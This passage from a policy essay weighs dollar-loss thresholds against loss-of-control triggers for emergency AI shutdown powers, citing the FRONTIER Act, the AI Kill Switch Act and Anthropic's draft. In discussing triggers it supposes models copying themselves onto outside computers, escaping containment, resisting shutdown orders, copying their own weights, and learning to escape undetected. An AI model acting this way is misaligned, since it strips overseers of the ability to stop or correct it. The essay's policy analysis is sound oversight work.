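Supporters of a high threshold have a serious worry about arbitrary power. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He noted that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. If the government had to show a risk of $1 billion in damage, a judge would have a reason to refuse an order based on a grudge.

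But other limits on officials could provide much of the same protection without making them predict a billion-dollar loss. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the company could get a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The AI Kill Switch Act would require an order to be proportionate and would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, although the order would stay in force meanwhile.

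Legal certainty is the other main argument for dollar limits. A company can plan around a number more easily than around a phrase like "loss of control", and a court can check past losses against invoices and insurance claims. But the shutdown powers in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft depend on future losses. Neither threshold specifies how probable the $1 billion loss has to be, so both are less exact than they look. Officials who agree that a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $5 billion in damage next month could still disagree about whether it meets the test.

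The case for control-based triggers is that they let officials act before the harm occurs. If a system is copying itself onto outside computers, an official who has to wait for evidence of a coming billion-dollar loss may not get it until the copies are very hard to remove. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. A short suspension is reversible, though it may harm hospitals or businesses that depend on the model.

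Control-based triggers can also catch trivial events. A shopping agent that buys something when its user only wanted a price has pursued a goal that nobody intended, so this could count as a loss-of-control scenario under a literal reading of the AI Kill Switch Act. If a company's agents did 10 million tasks a day and one in a million went wrong in this way, the company would have to file 10 reports a day, and officials might miss an important one. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over an unwanted purchase, but it would not reduce the number of reports.

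Measuring loss of control is also a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that no agreed methods exist for doing so and that the framework would leave a government body to develop them later, together with the companies it measures. A company that must report escapes might also respond by training its models until it no longer sees any, which may only teach the models to escape undetected.

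More concrete triggers would reduce trivial reports and arguments over definitions. Cimino's example, a model breaking containment and gaining access to outside systems, is much easier to recognise than loss of control in general. That trigger would cover the Hugging Face breach but not the unwanted purchase. Lawmakers could add others, such as a model resisting an order to shut down or copying its own weights without permission. A mistaken report takes up some of a company's staff time, while a mistaken shutdown could disrupt thousands of businesses, so it makes sense to require less evidence for a report or a brief restriction than for a suspension of several months.

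Even concrete triggers would miss a gradual loss of control, in which no model escapes and every system does what its owner asked. The triggers in the American texts depend on a dangerous incident, and a hospital that can no longer treat patients without its AI system hasn't had one. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to addressing this problem. It directs officials to consider backup systems for operations that depend on AI, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Without those backups, the government may have the legal power to stop a model but be afraid to use it.
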